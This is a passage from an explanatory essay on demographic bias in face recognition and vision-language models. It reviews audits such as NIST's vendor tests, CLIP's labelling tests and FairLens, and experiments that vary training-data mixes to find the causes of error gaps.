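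Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, while neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men. This suggests that public criticism prompted the improvements at the companies in the first audit, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too. The companies in the first audit could also have tuned their programs to this kind of portrait. The auditors had not shared the test set, but their paper contained enough information for anyone to rebuild it from the parliaments' websites.

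IBM repeated the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the 16.97% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. Its figure was lower because it counted only answers that the program gave with at least 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini's method could also understate a program's error rate, since they left out any face that the program failed to detect.

### NIST's tests of face recognition

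Recognising someone's face is a different task from guessing their sex. A face recognition program scores how similar the faces in two photographs are and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. In a false match, the program matches pictures of two different people, which may let in an impostor or lead police to the wrong suspect. In a missed match, it fails to match two pictures of the same person, who may then have to try again at a passport gate.

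The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests such programs for their developers, measured both errors on a much larger scale. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million pictures of 8.49 million people. The pictures were police mugshots, visa photos, portraits from applications for immigration benefits and snapshots from border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the rest, Grother and colleagues used country of birth instead and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

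False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. The rates on the application portraits were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe, although several algorithms from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces. Women had false match rates two to five times as high as men's. Rates of missed matches differed much less, usually by a factor below 3.

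A large ratio between two groups' error rates can reflect a small absolute difference. If one group's false match rate is 1 in 100,000 and another's is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 100 but the difference is about 0.1 percentage points. The ratio matters more in practice because these programs may make millions of comparisons a day.

Missed matches and false matches seem to have different causes. In the mugshots, which police take with a setup designed to suit all races, Black people had the lowest rate of missed matches. In the hurried border snapshots, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. The algorithms were the same, so photography probably explains much of this difference, although Grother and colleagues warn that the time between a person's two mugshots could have affected the mugshot result. The large gaps in false matches, however, appeared even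 in high-quality portraits.

The false matches have several possible explanations, and NIST neither retrained any algorithm nor tried to identify causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page that presents newer results, attributes false matches primarily to anatomical similarity between faces, but adds that gaps between groups can arise when the training data under-represents a group. These explanations are compatible, because a network trained on few faces from one region may never learn the details that distinguish them, and so give pairs of different people from that region higher similarity scores. When the same threshold applies to everyone, higher scores produce more false matches.

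Such gaps can be avoided. In 2019 a few developers, including Idemia and NEC, submitted database-search algorithms that showed no detectable difference in false matches between groups when Grother and colleagues tested them.

### Current gaps, and what a search does to them

Some recent face recognition algorithms still have much higher false match rates for some demographic groups than for others. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes one that the company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023. When it compared different people of the same sex, age group and country of birth, its false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or younger and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The highest of these rates is more than 200 times the lowest. Other algorithms have smaller gaps, so this one does not represent the whole industry.

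Police forces and shops often compare a face with a whole database instead of one picture. If the database contains *N* people and each comparison has a false match rate *m*, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*N*, or roughly *N* × *m* when that product is small. With a false match rate of one in a million, a casino that checks visitors against a list of 500 banned gamblers would wrongly stop about 5 of every 10,000 visitors.

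The make-up of the database can widen or narrow the gap between groups. In another of Grother's examples, group A has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and group B of 1 in 10 million, and false matches occur only within a group. The database holds 20,000 members of A and 80,000 of B. After 1,000 searches for people from each group who are not in the database, about 200 members of A and 8 of B have a false match. The algorithm is no fairer, but A has 25 times as many false matches as B, rather than 100 times as many, because B fills more of the database.

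NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, describes tests that searched a database of about 350,000 people with 858,098 photos. In one example, East Asian women received false matches about 200 times as often as Eastern European women, and in another, West African women received them about 19 times as often. In a third, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

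But the database held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches occur mainly within a group, equal numbers would reduce the factor for East Asian women from 200 to about 60 and raise the factor for West African women from 19 to about 50. NIST warns that the search results do not apply to other databases.

### The British police search

In December 2025 the British government published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of software that police were already using to compare pictures of suspects with photos in the Police National Database. At a low threshold, a search for a white person who was not in the database produced a false match in 0.04% of cases. The figure was 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men, a difference that an audit by race alone would have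 missed. Gender Shades had found a similar difference in another task.

The threshold strongly affected how many people suffered from this gap. The Guardian reported that police leaders raised it after learning of the bias in 2024. The share of searches that yielded a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained about losing leads, and the leaders reversed the decision. The police could reduce the harm without changing the training data, but they were unwilling to lose those leads. The Home Office has since bought another algorithm and says that independent tests found no statistically significant bias in it.

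### Animal and crime labels on pictures of people

None of these audits could reproduce Google's mistake of labeling people as gorillas, because the programs they tested could output only "male" or "female", or "match" or "no match". OpenAI tested for that mistake in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying text, as they describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP converts the picture and each possible label into separate lists of numbers, then selects the label whose list is most similar to the picture's. Users can therefore give it any labels without retraining it.

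For the test, OpenAI took 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a dataset designed to contain similar numbers of faces from seven racial groups. CLIP had to choose one label for each face from this list:

- 14 ordinary labels, each of which combined one of the seven racial groups with a gender
- four non-human labels: "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"
- three crime labels: "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"

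CLIP, a model from a leading laboratory, gave a non-human label to 4.9% of the pictures. The rate was about 14% for Black people and below 8% for every other group. Alciné had complained about the same kind of error, affecting the same group, six years earlier.

The rates cannot be used to predict what would happen in a photo app. CLIP had to pick one of the 21 labels even when none fitted well, whereas an app with a confidence threshold can leave a picture unlabelled. An app would also have thousands of harmless labels to choose from, such as "concert" or "graduation".

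The crime labels followed a different pattern. CLIP applied them to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women, and to 24.9% of the white people and 16.4% of the Black people. A shortage of white faces probably doesn't explain the rate for white people, so under-representation probably doesn't account for every insulting label.

The choice of labels also affected the results. Children had received many of the crime and animal labels, and OpenAI repeated the test with "child" added to the list. The share of three- to nine-year-olds whom CLIP labelled as criminals, thieves or suspicious people fell from 35.0% to 4.3%. The network and its training data had not changed, so the original list was one cause of those errors. The extra label made little difference for adults.

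OpenAI did not release CLIP's training data, but other developers trained similar models on public collections. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) used such models to test whether more data reduces these errors. They compared 14 models, some trained on about 400 million pairs of pictures and text and the others on about 2 billion. The test pictures were 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, which show people with neutral expressions in uniform conditions and are labelled with each person's self-reported race. The models had eight labels to choose from: "human being" and the seven animal and crime labels from OpenAI's test.

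With more training data, the models became less likely to label people as apes but more likely to label them as criminals. In the larger networks, the average probability of the label "criminal" rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men, but in the smaller networks it fell by 20% and 47%, respectively.

These are relative changes, so a rise of 65% could mean from 2% to 3.3% or from 40% to 66%. The probabilities of the eight labels also add up to 100%, so when a model assigns less to "gorilla", it must assign more to the other seven combined. This could explain part of the rise in "criminal", but it would not explain why the smaller networks moved in the opposite direction.

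This audit comes closer to identifying a cause than the others, because Birhane and colleagues could compare networks of the same design trained on different data. But the larger collection contained different pictures and captions from the smaller one, so the number of examples and their content changed together. The results contradict the hope that bias will disappear if a dataset is big enough. A collection five times as large can contain more pictures of Black men and also more captions that link them with crime.

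### Models that answer questions about a face

Newer models that take both images and text as input can answer questions, so they can produce insults or unfair judgments in more ways. Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, audited eight of these models with 1,505 photos of adults. For every photo, each model answered the same 69 questions on hiring, policing and healthcare, which gave nearly 104,000 answers per model. A typical question asks whether the person is more likely to be a police officer or a suspect.

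For many questions the right answer is "Cannot tell", because a face does not reveal whether someone is a criminal or in pain. Others supply the necessary facts, for instance that a candidate meets every requirement for a job, and the model should then follow those facts. FairLens has four main measures:

- Soundness is the share of multiple-choice answers that are right in this sense.
- The parity gap is the largest difference between groups in the rate of adverse answers, such as "suspect" or a refusal to invite someone to an interview.
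- The association rate is how often a model assigns a role or condition, such as "nurse" or "sick", when it should answer "Cannot tell". The association gap is the largest difference in this rate between groups.
- The bias rate is the share of free-text answers that a separate language model judges to be biased.

The results for four of the eight models show how far these measures can diverge. Gaps are in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

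| | Soundness | Parity gap | Association rate | Association gap | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 12.2 |
| InternVL3 | 88.1 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 21.9 | 6.2 | 99.0 | 0.7 | 14.6 |

Llama 3.2 Vision had the smallest association gap of the eight models because it guessed a role or condition for almost everyone. An audit limited to differences between groups would have ranked it first on this measure.

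Khazaie and colleagues also warn that a small gap can hide a large ratio. InternVL3 gave adverse answers to healthcare questions about 0.9% of the time for Black people and 0.1% for Asian people, a gap of less than one point but a ratio of nine. However, this ratio rests on very few adverse answers. The photos showed 171 Asian people, and six healthcare questions had an adverse option, so 0.1% is one adverse answer out of 1,026. Two more adverse answers for Asian people would have cut the ratio to about three. Khazaie and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calculate confidence intervals.

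Some of the scores may also reflect FairLens's scoring method. It treats any reply outside the listed options as wrong, so a model that refuses to recommend a stranger for a job gets a lower soundness score even if it has judged nobody by their face. This might partly explain why GPT-5.2 scored only 67.4% on the hiring questions, most of which allowed only "Yes" or "No". Some free-text questions ask what a security guard might wrongly suspect about the person, so a model that follows the instructions may write something that the judging model counts as biased.

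The eight models differ in size, design and training data, and FairLens does not separate the effects of these differences. Khazaie and colleagues propose a follow-up that could help, with developers prompting the models to abstain when a picture contains too little evidence. If a sentence of instructions made Llama 3.2 Vision answer "Cannot tell" where it should, its developers could prevent many of these judgements without collecting new photos.

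## Experiments that change the training data

Audits cannot show whether the training data caused an error gap. To find out, researchers train the same network several times, change only the training examples and compare the results on a fixed test set. Cowgill and colleagues also varied the data, but each of their programmers wrote a different program.

Researchers should keep the total number of training examples the same, because a larger set usually improves accuracy for everyone. They should also repeat each run, because a network starts from random numbers, so two runs on identical data give slightly different results. If a group's errors fall as its share of the data rises, and nothing else changes, the share is one cause of those errors. Any gap that remains at equal shares means something else contributes as well.

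### Face recognition with different racial mixes

In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues tested the assumption that a racially balanced dataset produces the fairest network. They built 89 training sets from BUPT-Balancedface, which contains pictures of 7,000 celebrities in each of four groups that its makers call African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Each training set had 5,000 people and 18 pictures per person, but the shares of the four groups varied.

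Gwilliam and colleagues trained a network on each set with ArcFace, a widely used method for face recognition. They then tested how accurately each network could tell whether two pictures showed the same person, using 6,000 pairs from each group. They measured bias by the variance of the network's accuracy across the four groups (the average squared distance from the mean), which is zero if the network is equally accurate for every group.

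The table shows five of the 89 sets. In the unequal ones, the other three groups share the remainder equally. Accuracies are percentages.

| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 13.5 |
| 30% African | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 8.2 |
| 30% Caucasian | 71.9 | 71.6 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 11.4 |
| 40% African | 74.5 | 71.9 | 80.3 | 75.6 | 9.4 |
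| 40% Caucasian | 71.6 | 71.3 | 81.4 | 74.8 | 16.5 |

With 30% African faces, the difference between the best and worst groups fell from 9 points to about 7.5, while the average accuracy stayed at 74.8%. Part of this improvement is probably luck. Of the 22 unequal sets closest to an equal split, 21 had a lower variance than the equal split. One of them gave extra weight to Caucasian faces, which the network already recognised best. That should not help the other groups catch up, so the run with the equal split may have been unlucky. Gwilliam and colleagues give no margin of error for these mixes.

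The sets with a 40% share are more reliable, and in those the variance was much lower with extra African faces than with extra Caucasian ones. In all 45 sets where each group's share was between 20% and 40%, the network was most accurate on Caucasian faces. Equal numbers therefore did not produce equal accuracy, even if the 30% mix had a smaller advantage than it seems.

Gwilliam and colleagues also trained networks on one group at a time, with five runs for each group. Accuracy on African faces depended heavily on the training group. It was 85.5% after training on African faces, 71.5% after training on Caucasian faces and 58.6% after training on Asian faces. But training only on Asian faces gave lower accuracy on pairs of Asian faces (71.8%) than training only on Caucasian faces (76.4%). A shortage of Asian pictures cannot explain this, because the collection has about 325,000 pictures each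 of Asian and Caucasian faces. Gwilliam and colleagues noticed that Asian and Indian faces filled more of the picture in the training data than in the test data, which may have made those training examples less useful.

### Leaving out a whole group

In *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022) trained 16 networks of the same design. They trained 15 on different combinations of the four racial groups in BUPT-Balancedface, covering every possible combination, and one on a larger, skewed collection. The network trained on all four groups was 94.9% accurate on African faces, 94.4% on Asian faces, 97.0% on Caucasian faces and 95.5% on Indian faces.

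When Kolla and Savadamuthu left a group out of the training data, accuracy on that group fell by 11.8 points for African faces, 8.8 for Asian, 4.9 for Caucasian and 3.4 for Indian. Leaving out a group also removed about a quarter of the training pictures, but that explains little of the loss, because accuracy for the remaining groups never fell by more than 1.3 points.

The spread between groups, measured by the standard deviation, was 1.13 points when the network was trained on all four groups. The smallest spread of the 16 runs, 1.10 points, came from leaving out Caucasian faces. That network was less accurate for every group than the one trained on all four, so a developer who looked only at the spread would have chosen the worse network.

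The larger collection had about 5 million pictures, and 76.3% of the faces were Caucasian. Training on it gave higher accuracy for every group than training on the balanced set, with almost the same spread (1.16). Only 2.6% of the faces were Indian, or about 130,000 pictures if that share applies to pictures rather than people. Accuracy on Indian faces was still 97.3%, compared with 95.5% for the balanced set, which had about twice as many pictures of them. Rolf and colleagues' formula for a group's error includes this benefit from other groups' data.

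But the two networks are equally fair only if fairness means similar differences in accuracy between groups. The error rate for Asian faces was 1.9 times the rate for Caucasian faces with the balanced set and 3.7 times with the larger set.

Both racial experiments used the same test collection. Kolla and Savadamuthu used a gender classifier to estimate that women make up 1.6% of its African part and between 26% and 32% of the other parts. Face recognition generally works less well for women, so the test probably overstates accuracy for African faces. The true share of women in the African part may be higher than 1.6%, since Gender Shades found that such classifiers often mistake darker-skinned women for men.

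### Balancing men and women

*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reviews several experiments by Vítor Albiero and colleagues, who varied the share of women instead of the racial mix. Each of the five training sets had about 22,500 people and 1.9 million pictures. The table gives the percentage of pairs of photos of the same person that the network accepted as a match at a strict threshold, when tested on mugshot-style photos of Americans.

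| Women in the training data | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 90.9 | 98.6 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| White women | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 94.9 |
| Black men | 94.8 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Black women | 98.4 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 98.6 | 97.9 |

Training on equal numbers of men and women left an accuracy gap between them of 1.8 points among white people and 1.3 among Black people. With 75% women in the training data, the gaps shrank to 1.0 and 0.6, and with only women they reversed. Equal accuracy therefore required far more women than men. Accuracy for Black women was highest when a quarter of the training data showed men, another sign that pictures of one group can improve accuracy for another.

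The gap between men and women also depended on the test photos. On a collection from the University of Notre Dame, the network trained on equal shares of men and women accepted 99.99% of the men's genuine pairs and 99.95% of the women's.

### Skin lesions, face detection and gaze

Three experiments from 2026 applied similar designs to other tasks. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions. They built seven training sets that ranged from men only to women only, each with equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions. Using five random selections of patients and three training methods, they completed 105 runs and tested each on equal numbers of men and women.

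The standard network was clearly less accurate for women when it was trained only on men or on a set with 5% women. Training on equal numbers of women and men removed most of the gap, as did training on sets with 75% or even 95% women. A few male patients were therefore enough to keep the network accurate for men. The effect of the sex mix was weaker on pictures from Italy and Brazil. Raumanns and colleagues did not run significance tests.

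Raumanns and colleagues contrast this result with an earlier study of a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 pictures. Men were the majority in that training data too, but the network showed no significant difference between the sexes. The researchers suspect that this was because the dataset was larger, as the theory predicts when a gap comes from too few examples.

A further 45 runs varied the patients' ages. The networks did best on patients aged 50 or younger and worst on those over 80, whether most of the training patients were young or old. The set with mostly older patients was only half as large as the one with mostly younger patients, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the age mix. However, the mostly older set contained about 820 pictures of patients over 80 and 120 of patients aged 50 or younger, and networks trained on it were still more accurate for the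 younger group. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that wrinkles and changes in pigment hide the signs of disease in older skin.

Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, studied face detection, in which a network finds the faces in a picture without identifying anyone. They left one ethnic group at a time out of the training data, kept the number of training pictures the same and averaged the results of three runs. The table gives the percentage of each group's faces that the network found.

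| Group left out of training | Asian | Black | Indian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.0 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 89.5 |
| Black | 91.1 | 83.5 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| Indian | 90.8 | 86.5 | 92.0 | 89.4 |

Leaving a group out of the training data clearly lowered that group's detection rate only for Black faces, and by just two or three points. The network detected Asian and Indian faces as well as before, even when the training data contained none. It also detected them at a slightly higher rate than white faces, although white people made up 71% of the full dataset. Black faces had the lowest detection rate even when the training data included them.

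When Moussi and colleagues left women out of the training data, the network still found 74.5% of women's faces and 73.1% of men's. When trained on both sexes, it found 76.0% and 73.0%. The gap narrowed almost entirely because the network became worse at finding women. One person labelled everybody's perceived ethnicity and sex, and Moussi and colleagues give no margins of error, so small differences in these figures may not be real.

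Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, tried to repair a skewed dataset. Gaze estimation works out where a person is looking, for instance to warn a driver who is not watching the road. The training set had about 119,000 pictures of white people, 64,000 of Asian people and 13,000 of Black people. Akgül and colleagues duplicated pictures of the two smaller groups until all three groups had the same number, then retrained five existing models.

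All five models were originally less accurate for Black people than for white people. Duplication narrowed this gap for three models and widened it for two. PureGaze's gap fell from 1.5 degrees to 1.1, while CrossGaze's grew from 0.8 to 1.5. On a second set of pictures, however, duplication reduced CrossGaze's gap from 4.4 degrees to 3.2, partly because its errors for white people increased. These inconsistent results are unsurprising, since copies add no new information about a group.

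How much a group's own data matters therefore depends on the task. Removing African faces from the training data lowered recognition scores for African faces by about 12 points, while leaving out Black people lowered their face detection scores by two or three. Recognition requires a network to learn the small differences between faces within a group, whereas detection requires only the features that faces have in common.

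### More people or more varied pictures

A network can learn different things from two training sets that contain the same number of pictures of a group. Gwilliam and colleagues started with a dataset that had 10 pictures each of 2,500 people per group. They then compared two ways of adding 12,500 pictures of one group, either with five more pictures of each person in that group or with 10 pictures each of 1,250 new people.

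The extra pictures of familiar people improved accuracy more in all but one of the comparisons. Face recognition is an exception to the principle that another picture of the same face adds little, because the network has to learn which changes in a face to ignore, such as a new expression or different light. It can learn this only from several pictures of the same person. For a label such as "person", pictures of new people may well have been more useful.

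Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024), in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, isolated the effect of variety more strictly. They found 5,000 men with at least 12 clean-shaven and 12 bearded or moustached pictures each. They then built training sets with 12 pictures of every man and changed only the proportion with facial hair. In one version of the experiment, each man had both kinds of picture, while in the other, each man's pictures were either all clean-shaven or all with facial hair. Every set also contained the same 60,000 pictures of women, and they repeated each training run five times.

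Networks trained on images of the same man both with and without facial hair always did better than those trained on images of him in only one style, even when the overall proportions were equal, so a table of counts would not have shown the difference.

But an equal mix did not remove the gap between facial hairstyles. Among white men, the hardest task was comparing a clean-shaven picture with a bearded one. Ozturk and colleagues measured the separation between the network's scores for pairs showing the same man and pairs showing different men, relative to the variation in the scores. For the mixed pairs, the separation rose from 4.76 after training on clean-shaven pictures only to 5.00 after balanced training. For pairs in which both pictures showed facial hair, it rose from 5.36 to 5.65, so the gap stayed much the same. Models trained on up to 12 million pictures were more accurate on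 every kind of pair but had larger gaps.

### Hairstyle, brightness and picture quality

Facial hair can also distort a comparison between races. Ozturk and colleagues tested a model trained on 12 million pictures. It did better for white men when both pictures in a pair showed a clean-shaven face, and better for Black men when either picture showed facial hair. An auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions about race by changing how many men in the test set had facial hair.

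Hair also affects the accuracy gap between women and men. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* reports that in the mugshot-style photos, the visible face filled 25% to 45% of the picture for most women and 45% to 70% for most men. Women's hair more often covered their ears and the sides of their faces. Albiero and colleagues masked the areas rarely visible in women's pictures, then matched each woman's picture with a man's that showed a similar area of face.

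They did not retrain the network, which had learned from a dataset with many more men than women. In the matched pictures, women still had the same rate of missed matches as men or a slightly lower one, among both Black and white people. Hairstyles in the test pictures had caused most of the gap between women and men, rather than the proportions of each in the training data.

Women still had more false matches. The review attributes this to women's faces being inherently more similar to one another, but its evidence is similarity scores from a network trained on fewer women than men. In the review's own results, the network trained only on women was more accurate for women than for men, which is evidence against the difference being inherent.

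Other suspected causes had little effect. In one experiment, researchers rated skin tone in pictures of Black men and compared pairs that the network wrongly scored as very similar with ordinary pairs. Dark skin was about as common in both. In another, matching 464 pictures of women with 464 pictures of men by facial proportions did not change the gap. The skin-tone result applies to photos taken under controlled lighting, so it does not rule out problems with dark skin in dim light.

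Brightness can cause face recognition errors for people of any skin colour. Ozturk and colleagues cite a study in which pairs of images received higher similarity scores, and so produced more false matches, when both faces were overexposed or both were underexposed. A camera that exposes light skin correctly and dark skin badly would therefore create a racial gap in false matches, even with a balanced training dataset.

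Kolla and Savadamuthu suspect that picture quality also explains why training on African faces produced smaller gaps than training on other groups. A rating program gave the African training pictures an average quality score of 71.6 and the Asian ones 66.6, though the researchers warn that the program may itself be biased. Akgül and colleagues similarly suggest that duplication failed in some cases because pictures of one group had poorer contrast, which copying would not correct, or because its members tended to appear in particular places.

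### Hooker's case against blaming only the data

Sara Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, argued that developers cannot prevent every gap by improving the data, and that their design choices can create or widen gaps. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, her first point is that developers who want to repair a dataset must know in advance which characteristics will cause harm and must have complete, reliable labels for them. Developers rarely meet these conditions. A team that had carefully labelled race and sex would still have missed the effect of beards.

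One of Hooker's examples of a design choice is compression, which shrinks a trained network to fit on a phone, for instance by deleting the adjustable numbers that seem to matter least. Compression may hardly change average accuracy but still make the network less accurate for a small group.

The length of training can have a similar effect, because networks tend to learn common patterns before rare ones. Stopping early saves money, but the network may not yet have learned the patterns that matter for a small group. Differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's record can influence a system, also reduces accuracy more for small groups, because patterns that appear in only a few records may disappear.

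In all three examples, the design choice hurts a group because that group is rare in the training data. Hooker's argument therefore shows that data and design can cause a gap together, and does not make data less important.

Experiments confirm that a system's design can change the accuracy gap between groups even when the training data stays the same. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes a comparison in which researchers changed only the loss function, the formula that measures a network's error during training. With the standard function, the network accepted 91.4% of genuine pairs (two photos of the same person) for Black men and 70.1% for Black women. With a newer function that pushes the network's representations of different people's faces further apart, it accepted 95.9% and 86.7%, so the gap fell from 21 percentage points to 9.

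The researchers then balanced this dataset by deleting pictures of men. Accuracy for Black women rose from 70.1% to 84.8% with the standard loss function but fell from 86.7% to 82.8% with the newer one, so the effect of balancing depended on which loss function was used to train the network.

Gong, Liu and Jain (2020), in *Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier*, kept a racially balanced training set and changed the network so that parts of it adapted to each group. The spread in accuracy across groups fell from 1.11 points to 0.60. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, removed information about age, sex and race from a model's numerical representation of each chest X-ray. This reduced the differences between age groups in how often the system called ill patients healthy, although the set of training patients stayed the same.

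The opposing view is that data still matters more than design in many tasks, which is close to LeCun's position in the PULSE argument. Gwilliam and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view. They trained four face recognition models on one group at a time and concluded that data was "clearly the determining factor". When trained on African faces, the models had accuracies on African test faces ranging from 73.7% to 85.5%, a difference of about 12 points. Switching the best model's training data from African to Asian faces lowered its accuracy by 27 points.

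However, this comparison was more likely to find a large effect from the data than from the model, because Gwilliam and colleagues replaced one group with another completely, while all four models used the same basic network and differed mainly in their loss functions. Few developers face such an extreme choice of data. Raising the African share from 25% to 30% changed accuracy on African faces by only 1.3 points, much less than the difference between models.

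*On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* adds a practical reason to work on design. Developers often cannot get a perfectly balanced dataset, because the available records reflect existing inequalities, but they can choose the network and loss function.

### What "the data did it" means

People who blame the data for a failure may mean several things, and different experiments would test them.

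- **Too few examples:** More pictures of the group should reduce its errors, even if they resemble the ones already there. In face recognition, this explanation fits African faces best.
- **Too little variety:** Errors should fall if developers replace some of the group's pictures with more varied ones and keep the number the same, as happened when men appeared both with and without beards.
- **Poor quality:** Better pictures of the same people should help, while more pictures with the same fault should not. No change to the training data can repair faulty pictures that users upload.

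Of the two explanations from inside Google, the former employees' was about numbers, while Zunger's remarks about contrast concern quality and possibly variety.

Google could have distinguished between these explanations with three training sets of equal size. One would keep the original mix, one would add well-lit photos of Black people, and one would add the same number of photos from concerts and parties. If both additions reduced the error equally, the shortage of Black faces would be the more likely cause. If only the concert photos helped, the data would still be the cause, but counting faces by race would not have revealed the problem. If neither helped, Google would have had to examine the camera, the network or the list of labels.

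## Evidence on developers, annotators and testers

The claim that a homogeneous team caused an AI failure may mean any of three things, and each predicts a different result in studies that compare people instead of datasets.

- Less biased individuals: engineers from an under-represented group write programs that treat the group more fairly than their colleagues' programs do.
- Less correlated errors: engineers from different groups are equally biased as individuals, but they make different mistakes, so combining their work cancels some of them out.
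- Better detection: people from the affected group are more likely to notice a fault, whoever caused it.

### Four hundred engineers with the same task

The 2019 experiment by Cowgill and colleagues tests all three versions to some extent. About 80% of its roughly 400 engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, and the task counted towards their grade. They had worked for 1.2 years on average, and 31% had already been software engineers at a household-name company. The other participants were freelancers with nearly four years' experience.

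Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores from the biographical details on a job application. The data came from an international survey of adult skills that includes a standardised test, so the researchers knew people's actual scores. Each program predicted the scores of 20,000 people outside its training data, which gave 8.2 million predictions.

One randomly chosen group of engineers received a representative training sample, and three groups received a skewed one. Cowgill and colleagues call the skewed sample a "dataset of convenience" in the experiment's public registration. Its selection was biased against women and matched stereotypes about who is good at mathematics.

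The researchers measured bias by comparing the predictions with people's real scores, and by changing only a person's recorded gender to see whether the prediction changed. Both checks are necessary, because a program's predictions can be unaffected by recorded gender and still be too low for women because of other details, such as their occupation.

Skewed data caused most of the bias, but the engineers' behaviour also contributed. Cowgill and colleagues attribute a third of the benefit of better data to greater effort. Engineers with the representative sample spent more hours on their programs and responded more strongly to rewards for accuracy, probably because an hour's work improves predictions more when the data is good. The one-third estimate is less certain than the total effect, because the researchers randomly assigned the data and the rewards but could not assign the hours engineers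 worked.

### Women's programs were no fairer

The experiment found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased programs. Engineers with low scores on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers did no better.

The result for women is more informative because the training sample was biased against women. It is evidence against the idea that belonging to a disadvantaged group is enough to make an engineer's code fairer to that group. About 116 participants were women, so the experiment could probably have detected a large difference between women and men but might have missed a small one.

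The evidence on minority engineers is much weaker. Only about 5% of the participants, some 20 people, were Black or Latino, which leaves about five in each of the four groups. The task also had a known bias against women, not against Black or Latino people. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a Black engineer would have built a fairer photo classifier.

Women could also have noticed that the sample treated women unfairly. If they did, it did not make their programs measurably fairer. But an engineer would have to count or compare the survey records to find the skew. Deborah Raji's discovery at Clarifai was different because anyone who looked through the pictures could see who was in them.

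### What less correlated errors can and cannot do

Cowgill and colleagues found that engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, and the pattern was clearest for gender. If one man's program overestimated a person's score, another man's program was more likely to overestimate it too. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's therefore improved accuracy more than averaging two men's.

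Suppose that each program's errors have a standard deviation of *σ*, and that the errors of any two programs have a correlation of *ρ*. If *ρ* is 1, the programs make exactly the same errors, and if it is 0, their errors are unrelated. The average of *k* programs then has errors with this standard deviation:

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*)

Suppose *σ* is 40 points. Averaging two programs reduces the typical error to 37.9 points if *ρ* is 0.8, and to 33.5 if *ρ* is 0.4. With a correlation of 0.8, adding more programs only reduces the typical error to about 35.8 points, so two engineers who make different mistakes can be more useful than a hundred who make similar ones.

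Averaging does not remove a mistake that all the programs share. If a man's program and a woman's program both underrate women by 8 points, their average also underrates women by 8 points. The women's programs in the experiment were no less biased than the men's, so averaging them probably made predictions more accurate overall but did little to close the gap between men and women.

The engineers worked alone, so Cowgill and colleagues calculated how pairs would have performed by combining their separate programs. Real teams usually discuss a problem and release one system, and their members may correct each other or talk each other into the same mistake. To get the benefit the researchers measured, a company would need several engineers to build separate versions and then average the results.

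Press coverage confused the two findings. VentureBeat seems to have misinterpreted the paper at first, reporting that white men were the worst at reducing AI bias, and then corrected its headline and text. The corrected article accurately says that individuals in every group were about equally biased. It still concludes that diverse teams reduce the chance of "compounding biases", but the experiment showed this for prediction errors in general, not for unfair treatment of a group.

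### Reminders and technical advice

Cowgill and colleagues reminded two groups about bias and also gave one of them a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for a skewed sample.

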